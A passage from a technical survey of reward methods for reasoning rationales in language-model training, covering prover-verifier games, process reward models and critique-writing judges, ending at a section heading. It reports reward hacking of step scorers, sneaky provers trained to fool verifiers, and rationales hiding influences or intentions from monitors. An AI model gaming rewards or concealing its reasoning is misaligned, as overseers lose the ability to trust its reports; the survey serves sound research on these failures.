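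A rationale can also leak the question. If the policy copies "Simplify 16/64" into its rationale, the reader has the question in both conditions and may solve it without help. Yu and colleagues therefore define a stricter measure, SR−, which also removes paraphrases of the question. Training with the ordinary SR reward raised SR− as well, so restated questions can't account for the whole improvement. However, SR− isn't designed to catch rationales that reword the answer. For one problem in the board game Go, the SR-trained model's entire rationale was "Black should capture the stone at F5," which leaks the answer in the same way as rationale D.

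Causal importance doesn't rule out D either. If the model is unsure of the answer until it writes "1/4" in the rationale and then copies it, the answer depends heavily on the rationale. Sample texts from the CIR-trained model contain more concrete steps than those from the outcome-trained model, but some steps are false. In one, the model converts the hexadecimal number 0x2 to 8 in decimal instead of 2. In another, it fills two lists with apparently arbitrary numbers and concludes that the answer is 557. The outcome reward should discourage such texts when they lead to wrong answers. But if every response in a group is wrong, only the CIR term distinguishes them, so training favours whichever wrong answer depends most on its rationale.

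### Rewards from a reader's success

Sufficiency compares two answers from the same reader. Other methods reward a rationale when it helps a reader reach the right answer.

Chang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Rapper*, did this for questions about images. One model writes a rationale, and a second reads it with the image and question, then gives an answer and a short explanation. The writer's reward is

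R = Z(P(reference answer | image, question, rationale)) + Z(CIDEr)

minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The probability comes from the reading model. CIDEr measures how closely the reader's explanation matches one that a person wrote, with more weight on distinctive phrases, and Z puts the two terms on a common scale for each question. Before this stage, the writer learns from rationales by a large language model that was given the answers. A filter keeps only those from which a question-answering model can recover the answer.

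On the VQA-X dataset, accuracy was 85.0% without either stage, 86.6% after the writer had learned from the language model, and 87.3% after reinforcement learning. The rationales also helped a model not involved in the training, raising its accuracy from 68.3% with no rationale to 69.8% with first-stage rationales and 74.5% with second-stage rationales. But leakage could explain much of this gain. For example, one printed rationale for a question about the weather is "The presence of a clear blue sky suggests that the weather is sunny". A weaker reader can copy "sunny" from a more accurate writer without using the image.

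Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, dealt with leakage explicitly, because their writer has the solution in its prompt. They train this "teacher" to write explanations, which then serve as training data for other models. The reward depends on a student model that reads the explanation:

R = r(solution) − λ × r(KL)

The term r(solution) is a likelihood reward that adds the student's average log-probability per token of the solution to a small multiple of the lowest one. The r(KL) term compares the teacher's next-token probabilities with the student's at every position in the explanation. Only the teacher is given the solution, so the term is large wherever the explanation takes a step that the student considered improbable. This term also adds a small multiple of the largest value to the average, so that a single large gap still counts in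 a long explanation.

In D, a teacher with the solution in its prompt is almost certain to write 1/4 after "The answer is". If the student gives 1/4 a probability of 0.3, the divergence there is about 1.2. In A, the student might give the 4 in "64 ÷ 16 = 4" a probability of 0.95, for a divergence of only 0.05. The penalty therefore favours small steps, but it is small for D too when the student already expects the answer.

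The table below shows the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter student model on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and a set of graduate-level science questions, for each source of explanations it learned from.

| Training data for the student | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1's rationales, polished by another model | 46.6 |
| Teacher with the full reward | 49.5 |
| Teacher without the lowest and highest values | 47.4 |
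| Teacher without r(KL) | 34.1 |

Without r(KL), the teacher learned to repeat the solution as its explanation, and students trained on its output did worse than untrained ones. With the full reward, a 7-billion-parameter teacher produced slightly better training data than DeepSeek-R1, which is nearly a hundred times its size. The 2.9-point lead is not large, given that each student answered every question only once and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

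A separate experiment supports the reward more directly. Cetin and colleagues sampled 16 explanations for each question, ranked them by reward, and trained a separate student on the explanations at each rank. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations generally did better, with a correlation of 0.89 between rank and accuracy. Neither term of the reward checks whether an explanation is true, but false explanations would presumably have made worse training data.

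### Prover-verifier games

A policy that can convince a reader may also be able to fool it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) addressed this by training a model to fool the reader. Their work at OpenAI used grade-school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family, which are now old.

A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution has the right answer. A much larger model, the prover, is trained to write convincing solutions, with right answers in its "helpful" role and wrong answers in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from all the provers so far, and then a new prover against that verifier.

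Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the solutions sampled for the same problem and role. The prover's reward is

R = c × s × V′ if V′ > 0, and −1 otherwise

where c is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and s is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. A helpful solution with V′ = 0.8 thus earns +0.8 if it is right and −0.8 if it is wrong. An unconvincing solution gets −1 even if it is right, which makes being convincing the first priority. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put the correctness of the answer first, but the verifiers improved less steadily. They suspect that the two roles developed different styles, so that the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

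Unlike a check on one question, the game can expose the flaw in rationale B. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, so the verifier may learn to accept this method. But a sneaky prover can then cancel the twos in 12/24 to argue for the wrong answer, 1/4, and the next verifier learns from that example.

To see whether people benefit, the researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. When the prover was trained only to get right answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. When it was trained with the game, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to judge as those of the starting model, and more of them were right.

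The game produced a prover with about 60% accuracy, compared with about 80% for training on answers alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Training worked well when the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's compute but became unstable with a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were hard to read. The human results cover only easy problems under time pressure, and some of the tests with sneaky solutions came from a pilot study with design flaws.

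### The case for leaving rationales unrewarded

People and monitoring programs read rationales to find out what a model is doing, for example whether it is exploiting a faulty test. The text is useful evidence partly because training doesn't reward the model for making it look good. Once a reward depends on the text, a rationale that mentions a shortcut may score worse than one that omits it, and training would then favour the omission. Researchers have found that training pressure on reasoning text can make it less informative.

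Kirchner and colleagues raise this concern about their own approach, warning that any pressure on the rationale might reduce accuracy and also encourage a model to hide its intentions, though they did not test for this. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable proof.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) first trains a solver for right answers and then leaves it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's output and plays a prover-verifier game against a verifier. In its honest role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, and it is rewarded for convincing the verifier only if that answer is right. On grade-school problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translator 56.9%, while a prover trained in the ordinary game scored 22.3%.

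The separation nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy, but Kim and Lee acknowledge that part of the difference may arise because the ordinary prover had no private reasoning before it wrote its proof. They also used small, dated models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. A translation can also justify an answer without describing how the solver found it, so monitoring what the solver did still requires reading the solver's own rationale.

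A rationale left out of the reward can still become uninformative, even if the policy has no incentive to conceal anything. The output of Kirchner and colleagues' prover became unintelligible when only answers were rewarded, and on many of the Stanford tasks the rationale became vague or irrelevant to the answer.

### Whether rewards for dependence escape the objection

A reward for causal importance appears to be an exception, because it measures how much the answer depends on the rationale rather than how much the rationale pleases a reader. If a policy's answer is fixed before it generates a rationale to justify it, truncating the rationale leaves the answer unchanged, and the reward is low.

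But a policy can also increase dependence by becoming worse at answering early. The reward compares its answer after the full rationale with its answers after shortened rationales, so the reward grows if those early answers get worse. Rewards for individual steps can also discourage useful checks. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) proposes deleting a random step during training, rewarding the model if its answer changes and penalising it otherwise. If rationale A ended with the check "4 × 16 = 64, so this is right", deleting that sentence would leave the answer at 1/4, and the model would be penalised for checking its work.

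The test itself can mislead, as Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found with a model that decides whether to speak up in a group conversation. Their reward is

R = 1 × (1 + 0.3 × dep) for a correct decision, and 0 for a wrong one

where dep is 1 if completing the rationale changes the decision that the model would make after a shortened one. They trained Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without reasoning. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent, it scored 0.536 before training, 0.520 with a reward for correct decisions alone and 0.549 with the bonus. These differences are no larger than those between repeated runs.

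They also found that, without any reasoning, the untrained model spoke in 98.9% of the cases where it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% with reasoning. Removing the rationale therefore changes how the model decides in general, as well as the information it has. A changed decision may show only that the model needs some reasoning text, not that it used the particular reasons in that text.

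A rationale can omit something that influenced the answer, even when the answer depends on the rationale. Suppose a question includes the remark "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and this leads the model to write an argument for B that never mentions the professor. Causal importance and sufficiency can both be high, because the answer may depend on the argument and a reader may find it easy to follow. Yu and colleagues did not test whether their rewards make such omissions more or less common.

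A newer method rewards the missing disclosure. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compare a model's answer to a question containing such a remark with its answer to the same question without it. A second model, the simulator, reads the first answer and its rationale and predicts the other answer. The rationale passes if

simulator(x, rationale, y, x′) = y′

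where x and y are the original question and answer, and x′ and y′ are the changed question and the model's actual answer to it. Training makes rationales that pass more likely and those that fail less likely. When a rationale fails, the model also tries to rewrite it so that it admits the influence, and the successful rewrites become training examples.

The reward requires the model to write rationales from which a reader can tell whether the professor's remark changed the answer, but the model can still follow the remark. For gpt-oss-120b on logical entailment questions, the simulator initially detected 12% of the answers that a remark had changed. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms on fewer than 3% of the others. Detection also improved for kinds of remark not in the training data. The model's accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points, perhaps because the reward included nothing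 for correct answers.

The improvement was much narrower than it appears from these figures. The simulator's predictions improved by only about 2 points on general changes, such as asking about a different substance or reversing the question, and training on remarks did not carry over to these changes. Training also barely helped with remarks that argued against an answer instead of for it. The model loses reward for hiding an influence only if the training examples test for that influence.

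## Reward models trained to score rationales and their steps

Rewards for dependence or readability score "Cancel the sixes" as highly as a correct division. To distinguish them, a reward has to depend on whether each step is valid, which no simple program can decide for ordinary prose. Developers can instead train a second model on examples of good and bad reasoning and use its score as the reward. That model learns whatever separates the good examples from the bad ones, so what it rewards depends heavily on where the labels come from. Mang and colleagues used labels from a stronger model with a marking scheme for each problem. Labels can also come from known answers, human annotators, or a model's attempts to finish a half-written solution.

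### Rationales written for right and wrong answers

In *Improving Language Model Reasoning with Self-motivated Learning*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024) take a question with a known answer and make the model argue for both the right answer and a wrong one. For example, one question is "Would a pear sink in water?" The rationale for "No" is that a pear has a density of about 0.6 g/cm³, less than water's, and less dense objects float, so the pear would float. The rationale for "Yes" has the same premises about density and floating but ends with the conclusion that the pear would sink.

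The full procedure is:

1. Give the model a question together with a right or wrong answer, and sample rationales for that answer.
2. Take the given answer away and let the model answer again from the question and the rationale.
3. Label the rationale good if both answers are right and bad if both are wrong. Discard the others.
4. Fine-tune the policy on the good rationales, and train a reward model on pairs of good and bad rationales for the same question.
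5. Train the policy further with PPO, using the reward model's score minus a penalty for drift.

The reward model r learns by minimising a ranking loss, averaged over the pairs:

L = −log σ(r(x, good) − r(x, bad)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The loss is 0.13 if the good rationale scores 2 points higher than the bad one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on this difference, so nobody has to define what an individual score means.

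The two pear rationales differ only in their last word. A reward model can rank them correctly by checking whether the conclusion follows from the densities or by learning that pears float, and the loss is the same either way. For "Simplify 16/64", a model given the answer 1/4 might write A or B. Both lead back to 1/4, so both become good examples. C is a natural justification for the wrong answer, 1/3. The training pairs then rank A and B above C, but never A above B. Another filter requires a good rationale to contain the right answer. D passes this filter, but A fails because, as written, it doesn't contain the answer.

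Feng and colleagues compared three rewards. The "simple" reward is positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. The "model" reward is the reward model's score. The "correction" reward is negative for a wrong answer and the larger of the other two rewards for a right one. They tested an old model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on five sets of arithmetic word problems and three sets of questions about dates, everyday life and combinations of facts. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

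| Dataset | Fine-tuned on answers only | STaR | Simple | Model | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | 71.1 | 75.7 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 76.3 |
| AddSub | 63.9 | 67.2 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| MultiArith | 11.7 | 72.8 | 76.1 | 68.3 | 80.0 |
| SVAMP | 45.7 | 44.3 | 50.7 | 54.0 | 55.3 |
| GSM8K | 12.6 | 17.3 | – | – | 18.9 |
| Date Understanding | 64.9 | 82.0 | 87.4 | 86.5 | 87.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.6 | 63.6 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 78.0 |
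| StrategyQA | 65.2 | 64.6 | 65.2 | 64.8 | 66.1 |
| Average without GSM8K | 57.0 | 67.2 | 72.2 | 70.3 | 74.2 |

The correction reward beat STaR and ordinary fine-tuning on all eight datasets. It beat the simple answer check by much less, about 37 of the 2,770 test questions in the seven datasets where both ran. On its own, the reward model did worse than the answer check on six of those seven. Feng and colleagues suspect reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the task better. The reward model's scores for wrong responses varied widely, and some were high.

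### Step labels from people

A single score for a whole rationale doesn't show where the rationale went wrong. A process reward model takes the question and the steps so far as input and gives a score after each step.

In 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared feedback on answers with feedback on steps, using mathematical word problems. According to the summary in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, feedback on answers alone needed fewer labels but often left "flaky" reasoning, and feedback on steps greatly reduced the errors. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of model-written solutions to MATH problems and published them as PRM800K. They trained a step model on the labels and used it to pick the best of many finished solutions. They did not train a policy to raise the step model's scores,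 which would have been a harder test because the policy would have changed its output to increase those scores.

An annotator would accept both steps of A, reject the cancellation in B, and reject only the second step of C. Human labels are therefore a good way to separate A from B, but they are expensive and contain mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in reward signals, cites an estimate from *DeepSeekMath* that about 20% of the PRM800K labels are wrong.

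### Step labels from finished attempts

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) computes the label for each step instead of collecting it from annotators. A program cuts a solution off after a given step and has a model finish it several times. The step's label is the fraction of attempts that reach the reference answer. In a cruder version, a step counts as good if at least one attempt reaches it.

Suppose that the program finishes each of the four rationales eight times from every step, with these (invented) results:

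| | Step | Attempts that reach 1/4 | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Both numbers divide by 16." | 6 of 8 | yes |
| A | "16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4." | 8 of 8 | yes |
| B | "There is a 6 on the top and a 6 on the bottom." | 7 of 8 | yes |
| B | "Cancel the sixes, which leaves 1 over 4." | 8 of 8 | no |
| C | "Both numbers divide by 16." | 6 of 8 | yes |
| C | "16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 3." | 1 of 8 | no |
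| D | None | – | – |

C's opening gets the same credit as A's, and only C's division error gets a low label. D has no steps to score.

B's cancellation is invalid, but it gets the highest possible label because every attempt that starts from "1 over 4" ends in 1/4. The label estimates how likely the model is to succeed from a given point, so a valid step toward a hard proof gets a low label if the model is too weak to finish the proof. A step model could still learn to reject digit cancelling if its training data contain enough other fractions where cancelling fails.

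In the method's first tests as a training reward, PPO with a reward at each step raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Using the same step model to choose among several of the trained policy's solutions raised accuracy further, to 89.1% on GSM8K and 43.5% on MATH.

### From step scores to a single reward

Many training methods need one number per response, so they have to combine the step scores, and how they do this affects what the policy learns to write. Common choices are the lowest score, the product and the sum. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* uses the proportion of correct steps, which is a mean.

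Suppose that a step model gives every valid step 0.9 and C's division slip 0.1. Now add four true but useless sentences to C, such as "16 is an even number":

| Response | Minimum | Product | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| C with four useless steps | 0.1 | 0.06 | 4.6 | 0.77 |

When sentence scores are summed, the padded version of C scores more than twice as much as A, even though C's answer is wrong. Any sentence with a positive score raises the total, so the policy can increase its reward by writing more. Taking the mean limits this effect, but padding can still dilute an error.

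The minimum and the product have the opposite fault. An extra step can never raise them, so the safest response has very few steps, each hard to dispute. If the program treats "The answer is 1/4" as a step, D may score at least as high as A.

### Training against a step model

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) tested open models from Skywork and Qwen that score reasoning steps. Skywork's models estimate the chance of success, so the reward is the last step's score. Qwen's model looks for the first error, so the reward is the lowest step score.

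They began by editing solutions without any training. Rewording a solution or making it more or less wordy usually moved the score by less than 0.1, as it should. But when they attached a solution to an unrelated question, the Qwen score hardly changed, while the Skywork score typically fell by about 0.8. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, the Qwen score collapsed for some solutions and stayed about the same for many others.

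They then searched for text that would raise the score of a wrong solution. Adding 100 optimised tokens raised the average score given by Skywork's smaller model from 0.24 to 0.95. The added text was mostly connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", along with formatting. The same tokens also raised the score on problems not used in the search, from 0.31 to 0.92. Skywork's larger model was much more resistant, and the score given by Qwen's model fell.

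That resistance did not carry over to reinforcement learning. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems, with a step model's score as its only reward. The reward rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. The policy learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning when Skywork's model scored it, and to write very little when Qwen's did, which avoided errors by leaving out substance.

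The low accuracy is unsurprising, since AIME is far too hard for a model of this size. The important result is how far the reward diverged from accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43% of the gain in reward to style, which Gupta and Joshi describe as the share that vanishes when the responses are rephrased. The other 57% is not evidence of better reasoning either, because the policy still got almost everything wrong. The step models had also seemed insensitive to style in the editing test, so the policy evidently learned styles that the edits had not covered.

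Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, used GRPO to train copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, rewarding one with an answer check and another with only the product of a step model's scores. The first reached 71.1% on GSM8K and the second 31.2%. While the second copy trained, the step model's score rose quickly but the number of right answers stayed nearly flat. This failure does not happen to every policy, since a 7-billion-parameter one reached 92.3% with the answer check and 92.0% with the step model.

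Agrawal and colleagues also scored responses to hard questions with a second step-scoring model, the one from *Math-Shepherd*. The policy trained on Qwen's step scores had learned to write responses that scored well on Qwen's model in particular. Its responses averaged 0.51 on that model and only 0.03 on the *Math-Shepherd* model.

### Why DeepSeek gave up step rewards

DeepSeek had used step rewards in *DeepSeekMath*, but its report on R1 lists them among the approaches that did not work. One reason was that a step reward model scores each step separately, and general reasoning has no clear boundaries between steps. A long exploration with false starts is harder to divide than the solution to a fraction problem, which can be split into sentences.

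DeepSeek also found it hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and people could not label enough steps for large-scale training. The company considered reward hacking inevitable once a trained step model supplied the reward. Retraining the step model to keep up with the policy would take more computing power and complicate the process. DeepSeek still thought step models useful for ranking finished responses or guiding a search, but not worth the added computation and complexity in large-scale reinforcement learning.

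These objections are strongest when step scores replace the answer check. Several methods from 2026 keep the answer check and give step scores a smaller role.

### Step scores when every answer is wrong

VeriGate uses the step model's scores only when every answer in a group is wrong, since checking the answers then gives no training signal. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training is ordinary GRPO. VeriGate also doesn't use the step model when all the answers are right. Groups with no right answer are common on hard questions. With a success rate of 5% and eight responses per question, they make up about two-thirds of groups.

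In those groups, each step gets credit for its own score and all later ones, as in the step-level version of GRPO, but VeriGate adds up the scores before normalising them:

cᵢⱼ = rᵢⱼ + rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ + … up to the last step of response i

The advantage of every token in step j is then cᵢⱼ minus the mean of all such sums in the group, divided by their standard deviation.

Suppose a group contains only C and another wrong response, which subtracts 4 from both numbers and gets 1/5. The step model gives C's two steps 0.9 and 0.1, and the other response's steps 0.2 and 0.1. Adding the scores from each step onward gives 1.0 and 0.1 for C, and 0.3 and 0.1 for the other response. The advantages are +1.69 and −0.74 for C, and −0.20 and −0.74 for the other response. Training therefore encourages C's first step, "Both numbers divide by 16", and discourages the mistake after it.

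The original group of A, B, C and D contains both right and wrong answers, so VeriGate would treat it exactly as GRPO does and reinforce B's cancellation.

These are the results for the smaller policy, as percentages of correct answers:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 |
| Answer check with Dr. GRPO | 71.8 | 44.4 | 15.7 |
| Product of step scores | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 |
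| Product of step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 71.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |
| VeriGate's step advantages on every question | 67.7 | 34.0 | 7.2 |
| VeriGate | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 |

Most of the improvement came from restricting the step model to all-wrong groups, which brought GSM8K accuracy back up from 31.2% to 71.0% even with the crude product. Assigning finer credit to individual steps added a little more.

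Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements over GRPO of about 20% for the smaller policy and 12% for the larger one. These are averages of relative gains, which look large where the starting score is low. The average score over six benchmarks rose by 3.0 percentage points for the smaller policy and 1.6 for the larger one. The larger policy's biggest relative gain was on AIME, where it got one more answer right out of thirty.

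Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages don't change if all the sums in a group are increased by the same amount or multiplied by the same factor, so a habit that inflates every response's sums equally has no effect. Padding, however, can make one response longer than the others. If the step scores are positive, that response's early steps have larger sums and get higher advantages. This problem is limited to groups where every response is wrong, but those groups have no right answer to correct it.

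### Step scores relative to other wrong answers

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use step scores on every question but remove the general bonus that wrong answers would receive. Their method is called PROGRS. It first turns the step scores of response i into one process score Sᵢ, mostly an average, with a deduction when the scores jump around within three neighbouring steps. The advantage is

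Aᵢ = A(outcome) + λ × S̃ᵢ

For a right answer, S̃ᵢ is Sᵢ. For a wrong answer, it is Sᵢ minus the average process score of the wrong answers in the group.

In one of the paper's examples, the policy has to find the largest value of (wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. It assumes that all four are equal and gets 3/4, but the maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. Its orderly reasoning receives a process score of 0.736. Wrong responses to this problem average 0.643, and subtracting that average leaves a bonus of 0.093. The response still ranks above wrong responses with messier reasoning, but the average bonus across all wrong responses is zero.

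For "Simplify 16/64", C is the only wrong response, so the average score of the wrong responses is C's own score and its bonus is zero. A and B keep their full process scores. If the step model accepts the cancellation, B gains as much as A. Centring therefore protects against high-scoring arguments for wrong answers, but not against invalid arguments for right ones.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the hardest MATH problems. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over ten runs.

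| Training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check, 8 responses per question | 68.4 | 48.8 | 12.3 |
| Answer check, 16 responses | 69.7 | 52.0 | 8.0 |
| PROGRS, 8 responses | 74.9 | 59.0 | 10.7 |
| PROGRS without centring | 67.8 | 54.0 | 8.3 |
| PROGRS without the deduction for uneven scores | 71.8 | 50.5 | 9.7 |

On MATH-500, the step scores helped only when combined with centring. Without centring, the policy did slightly worse than with the answer check alone. On AIME 2025, the answer check with 8 responses did best, though results on that benchmark are low and noisy.

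The results for a 7-billion-parameter policy were also mixed. PROGRS scored higher than the stronger run with an answer check on MATH-500 (81.5% to 77.3%) but lower on AMC (57.0% to 66.0%). The comparison also counts the responses each method samples but not the compute used to score them. The step model has 7 billion parameters, several times as many as the smaller policy, so DeepSeek's objection about compute still applies.

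### Mixed weights and reference steps

A policy cannot raise its score with confident prose if the step checker only compares its steps with a known solution. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such a checker for generated stories about objects that change hands and people who are related to one another. The program that generates the stories also supplies the correct steps. In a deductive question, the model tracks an object through gifts, loans and sales to find who has it. In an abductive question, it works out an event that the story leaves out.

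The reward is

R = 0.8 × P + 0.2 × A if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

where A is 1 for a right answer and P is 1 only if the whole rationale matches the correct steps. If rationale A is the reference solution for 16/64, the four responses earn 1, 0.2, 0 and 0.2. Their GRPO advantages are +1.69 for A, −0.39 for B and D, and −0.91 for C. Training now discourages B even though its answer is right. But it would discourage someone who divides both numbers by 4 twice just as much, because that solution doesn't match the reference.

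Zhu and colleagues varied the weight on P from 0 to 1 for a model with only 107 million parameters. With no weight on the steps, abductive performance fell below its level before reinforcement learning. A weight of 0.2 was enough to prevent this drop, and deductive performance was highest at 0.8. The test counts a response as correct only if its steps also match, so rewarding matching steps directly trains the model for what the test measures. The results are weaker evidence on whether this reward produces more right answers.

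*Reward Granularity in RLVR* measured answers and steps separately. It trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with a reward that compares the numbers in each step with a worked solution. Unlike the reward in the story experiments, this reward can give credit for correct steps even when the final answer is wrong. It also penalizes rationales more than one and a half times as long as the worked solution. The results on valid rationales and extra steps come from a sample of 45 test questions.

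| Weight on steps | Weight on answer | Accuracy (%) | Valid rationales (%) | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53.8 | 40 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4 | – | – |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1 | 60 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 63.7 | 22 | 6.5 |

Here the step reward alone gave the most right answers, whereas in the VeriGate experiment it led to collapse. The worked solutions give the step reward more information than a bare answer does, and the policy has no learned scorer to exploit. However, the policy's rationales became long and often contradicted themselves, and a far smaller share were valid than with the answer reward. Keeping a tenth of the weight on the answer lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and nearly tripled the share of valid rationales, though the sample was only 45 questions and the rise was from 10 to 27. Putting a tenth of the weight on the steps did worse than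 putting none on them, and it is unclear why.

Both experiments need correct steps for every training question. A story generator produces these steps automatically, and GSM8K includes worked solutions, but most questions with known answers have neither a generator nor worked solutions.

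## Judges that write reasons before giving a score

A judge can assess a rationale without a worked solution because it writes its own reasons for accepting or rejecting the rationale. The verdict that follows those reasons is the reward. This allows rewards for answers that no program can compare, such as proofs in ordinary English, but the reward depends on how well the judge reasons.

### From a critique to a number

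*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies generative verifiers, judges that reason about a solution in writing and then give a verdict such as "Correct" or "Incorrect". *Generative Verifiers* (2024), from Google, calls this reward modelling as next-token prediction. A generative verifier can redo a calculation or look for a counterexample before giving its verdict, whereas a step reward model gives its score directly.

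To assess rationale B, the judge would receive "Simplify 16/64", B's text and an instruction to look for errors. A good critique might be "The sixes are digits, not factors, so cancelling them is invalid", followed by "Incorrect".

The simplest conversion to a reward is 1 for "Correct" and 0 for "Incorrect". Another is the probability that the judge assigns to the favourable verdict after its critique k:

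r = P("Correct" | question, response, k)

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses a judge's confidence in this way, and also gives the judge the reference answer. As in VeriFree, using the probability removes the noise from sampling the verdict, but not the noise from the critique. The judge may give "Correct" a probability of 0.02 after a critique that identifies the false step in B, but 0.95 after one that misses it. Averaging over several critiques helps, but each one takes as much compute to generate as any other long text.

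A judge's score can also supplement an answer check. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to notice when a question about an image assumes something false. The rewards covered the answer, its format, and whether a judge found the reasoning coherent and supportive of the answer. The share of questions the model handled correctly rose from 75.9% to 79.5%. Supervised fine-tuning came first, and no run omitted the judge, so the judge's contribution is unknown.

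### Training a judge on known answers

A judge's verdict is a verifiable answer if the developer already knows whether the solution is correct, so the developer can train the judge the same way as a model that solves problems. The developer samples solutions to questions with reference answers and labels each solution c = 1 if its answer is right and c = 0 if it is wrong. The judge then writes several critiques of each solution, and every critique whose verdict agrees with c gets a reward of 1, so nobody has to write reference critiques.

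*J1* (2025) extends this to requests with no single right answer. It generates one good and one deliberately poor response to each request, so the correct preference is known before the judge compares them.

Labels that come from the final answer teach the judge to assess only the final answer. Rationale B ends in 1/4, so its label is "Correct". A critique that identifies the invalid digit cancellation and ends in "Incorrect" therefore earns 0, while one that overlooks it and ends in "Correct" earns 1. The judge can earn full reward on all four rationales by simplifying 16/64 itself and comparing its answer with theirs, without assessing any of the steps.

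Zhou and colleagues observed that judges tend to write their own solutions for comparison, even without being trained to. This is risky on hard problems because the judge's own solution may be wrong. When judges rejected correct solutions to the harder problems, 39.1% of the critiques contained a mistake in the judge's own attempt.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Better labels would still leave the critique itself unrewarded. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, show this for judges that compare two responses. If v* is the correct verdict on an input ξ, the judge's average reward on that input is

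π(v* | ξ)

which is the total probability of reaching v* by any critique. Two judges with the same probability earn the same reward, even if one finds the decisive error and the other prefers longer responses. Guessing is also easier for a judge than for a solver, since a random choice between two verdicts is right half the time.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* gives an example in which two judges compared advertisements that had a 100-character limit. OpenAI's o3 found that one response broke the limit and never named the product. The smaller o3-mini chose the same winner, but its reasons included the winner's "Under 100 Characters" heading and the emoji. Human annotators had listed four reasons; o3 matched three and o3-mini matched none.

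When the reward depended only on the verdict, the share of human reasons that the judge matched fell from 25% to 21%. It rose to 37% when the reward also depended on the reasons. Under the verdict-only reward, the share of the judge's reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The difference could not be detected from verdict accuracy during training, which was nearly identical in the two runs.

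Better reasons also made the judge more useful as a reward. A policy trained with the judge that learned from reasons scored 69.1% on a creative-writing benchmark, while one trained with the verdict-only judge scored 62.0%. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted them.

That method needs human reasons for every training example, and a valid reason that no annotator wrote earns nothing. Sun and colleagues instead score a critique from 0 to 1 on three properties:

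- Soundness depends on whether the responses support each claim and whether each inference follows.
- Coverage depends on whether the critique addresses the important differences, which another model lists without seeing the critique.
- Decision support depends on whether the claims that survive these checks are enough to justify the verdict.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three property scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, while their average is 0.63, so high scores on two properties make up less for a low score on the third than they would in an average.

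The method samples eight judgments per example. A correct verdict always ranks above an incorrect one, and when all eight verdicts are correct, the judge learns to prefer the best-scoring critique to the worst. Two judges with 8 billion parameters were 2.7 to 3.7 points more accurate on two benchmarks than when trained on verdicts from the same data. However, other models check the critiques, so their mistakes affect the reward for good reasons.

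### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the second check

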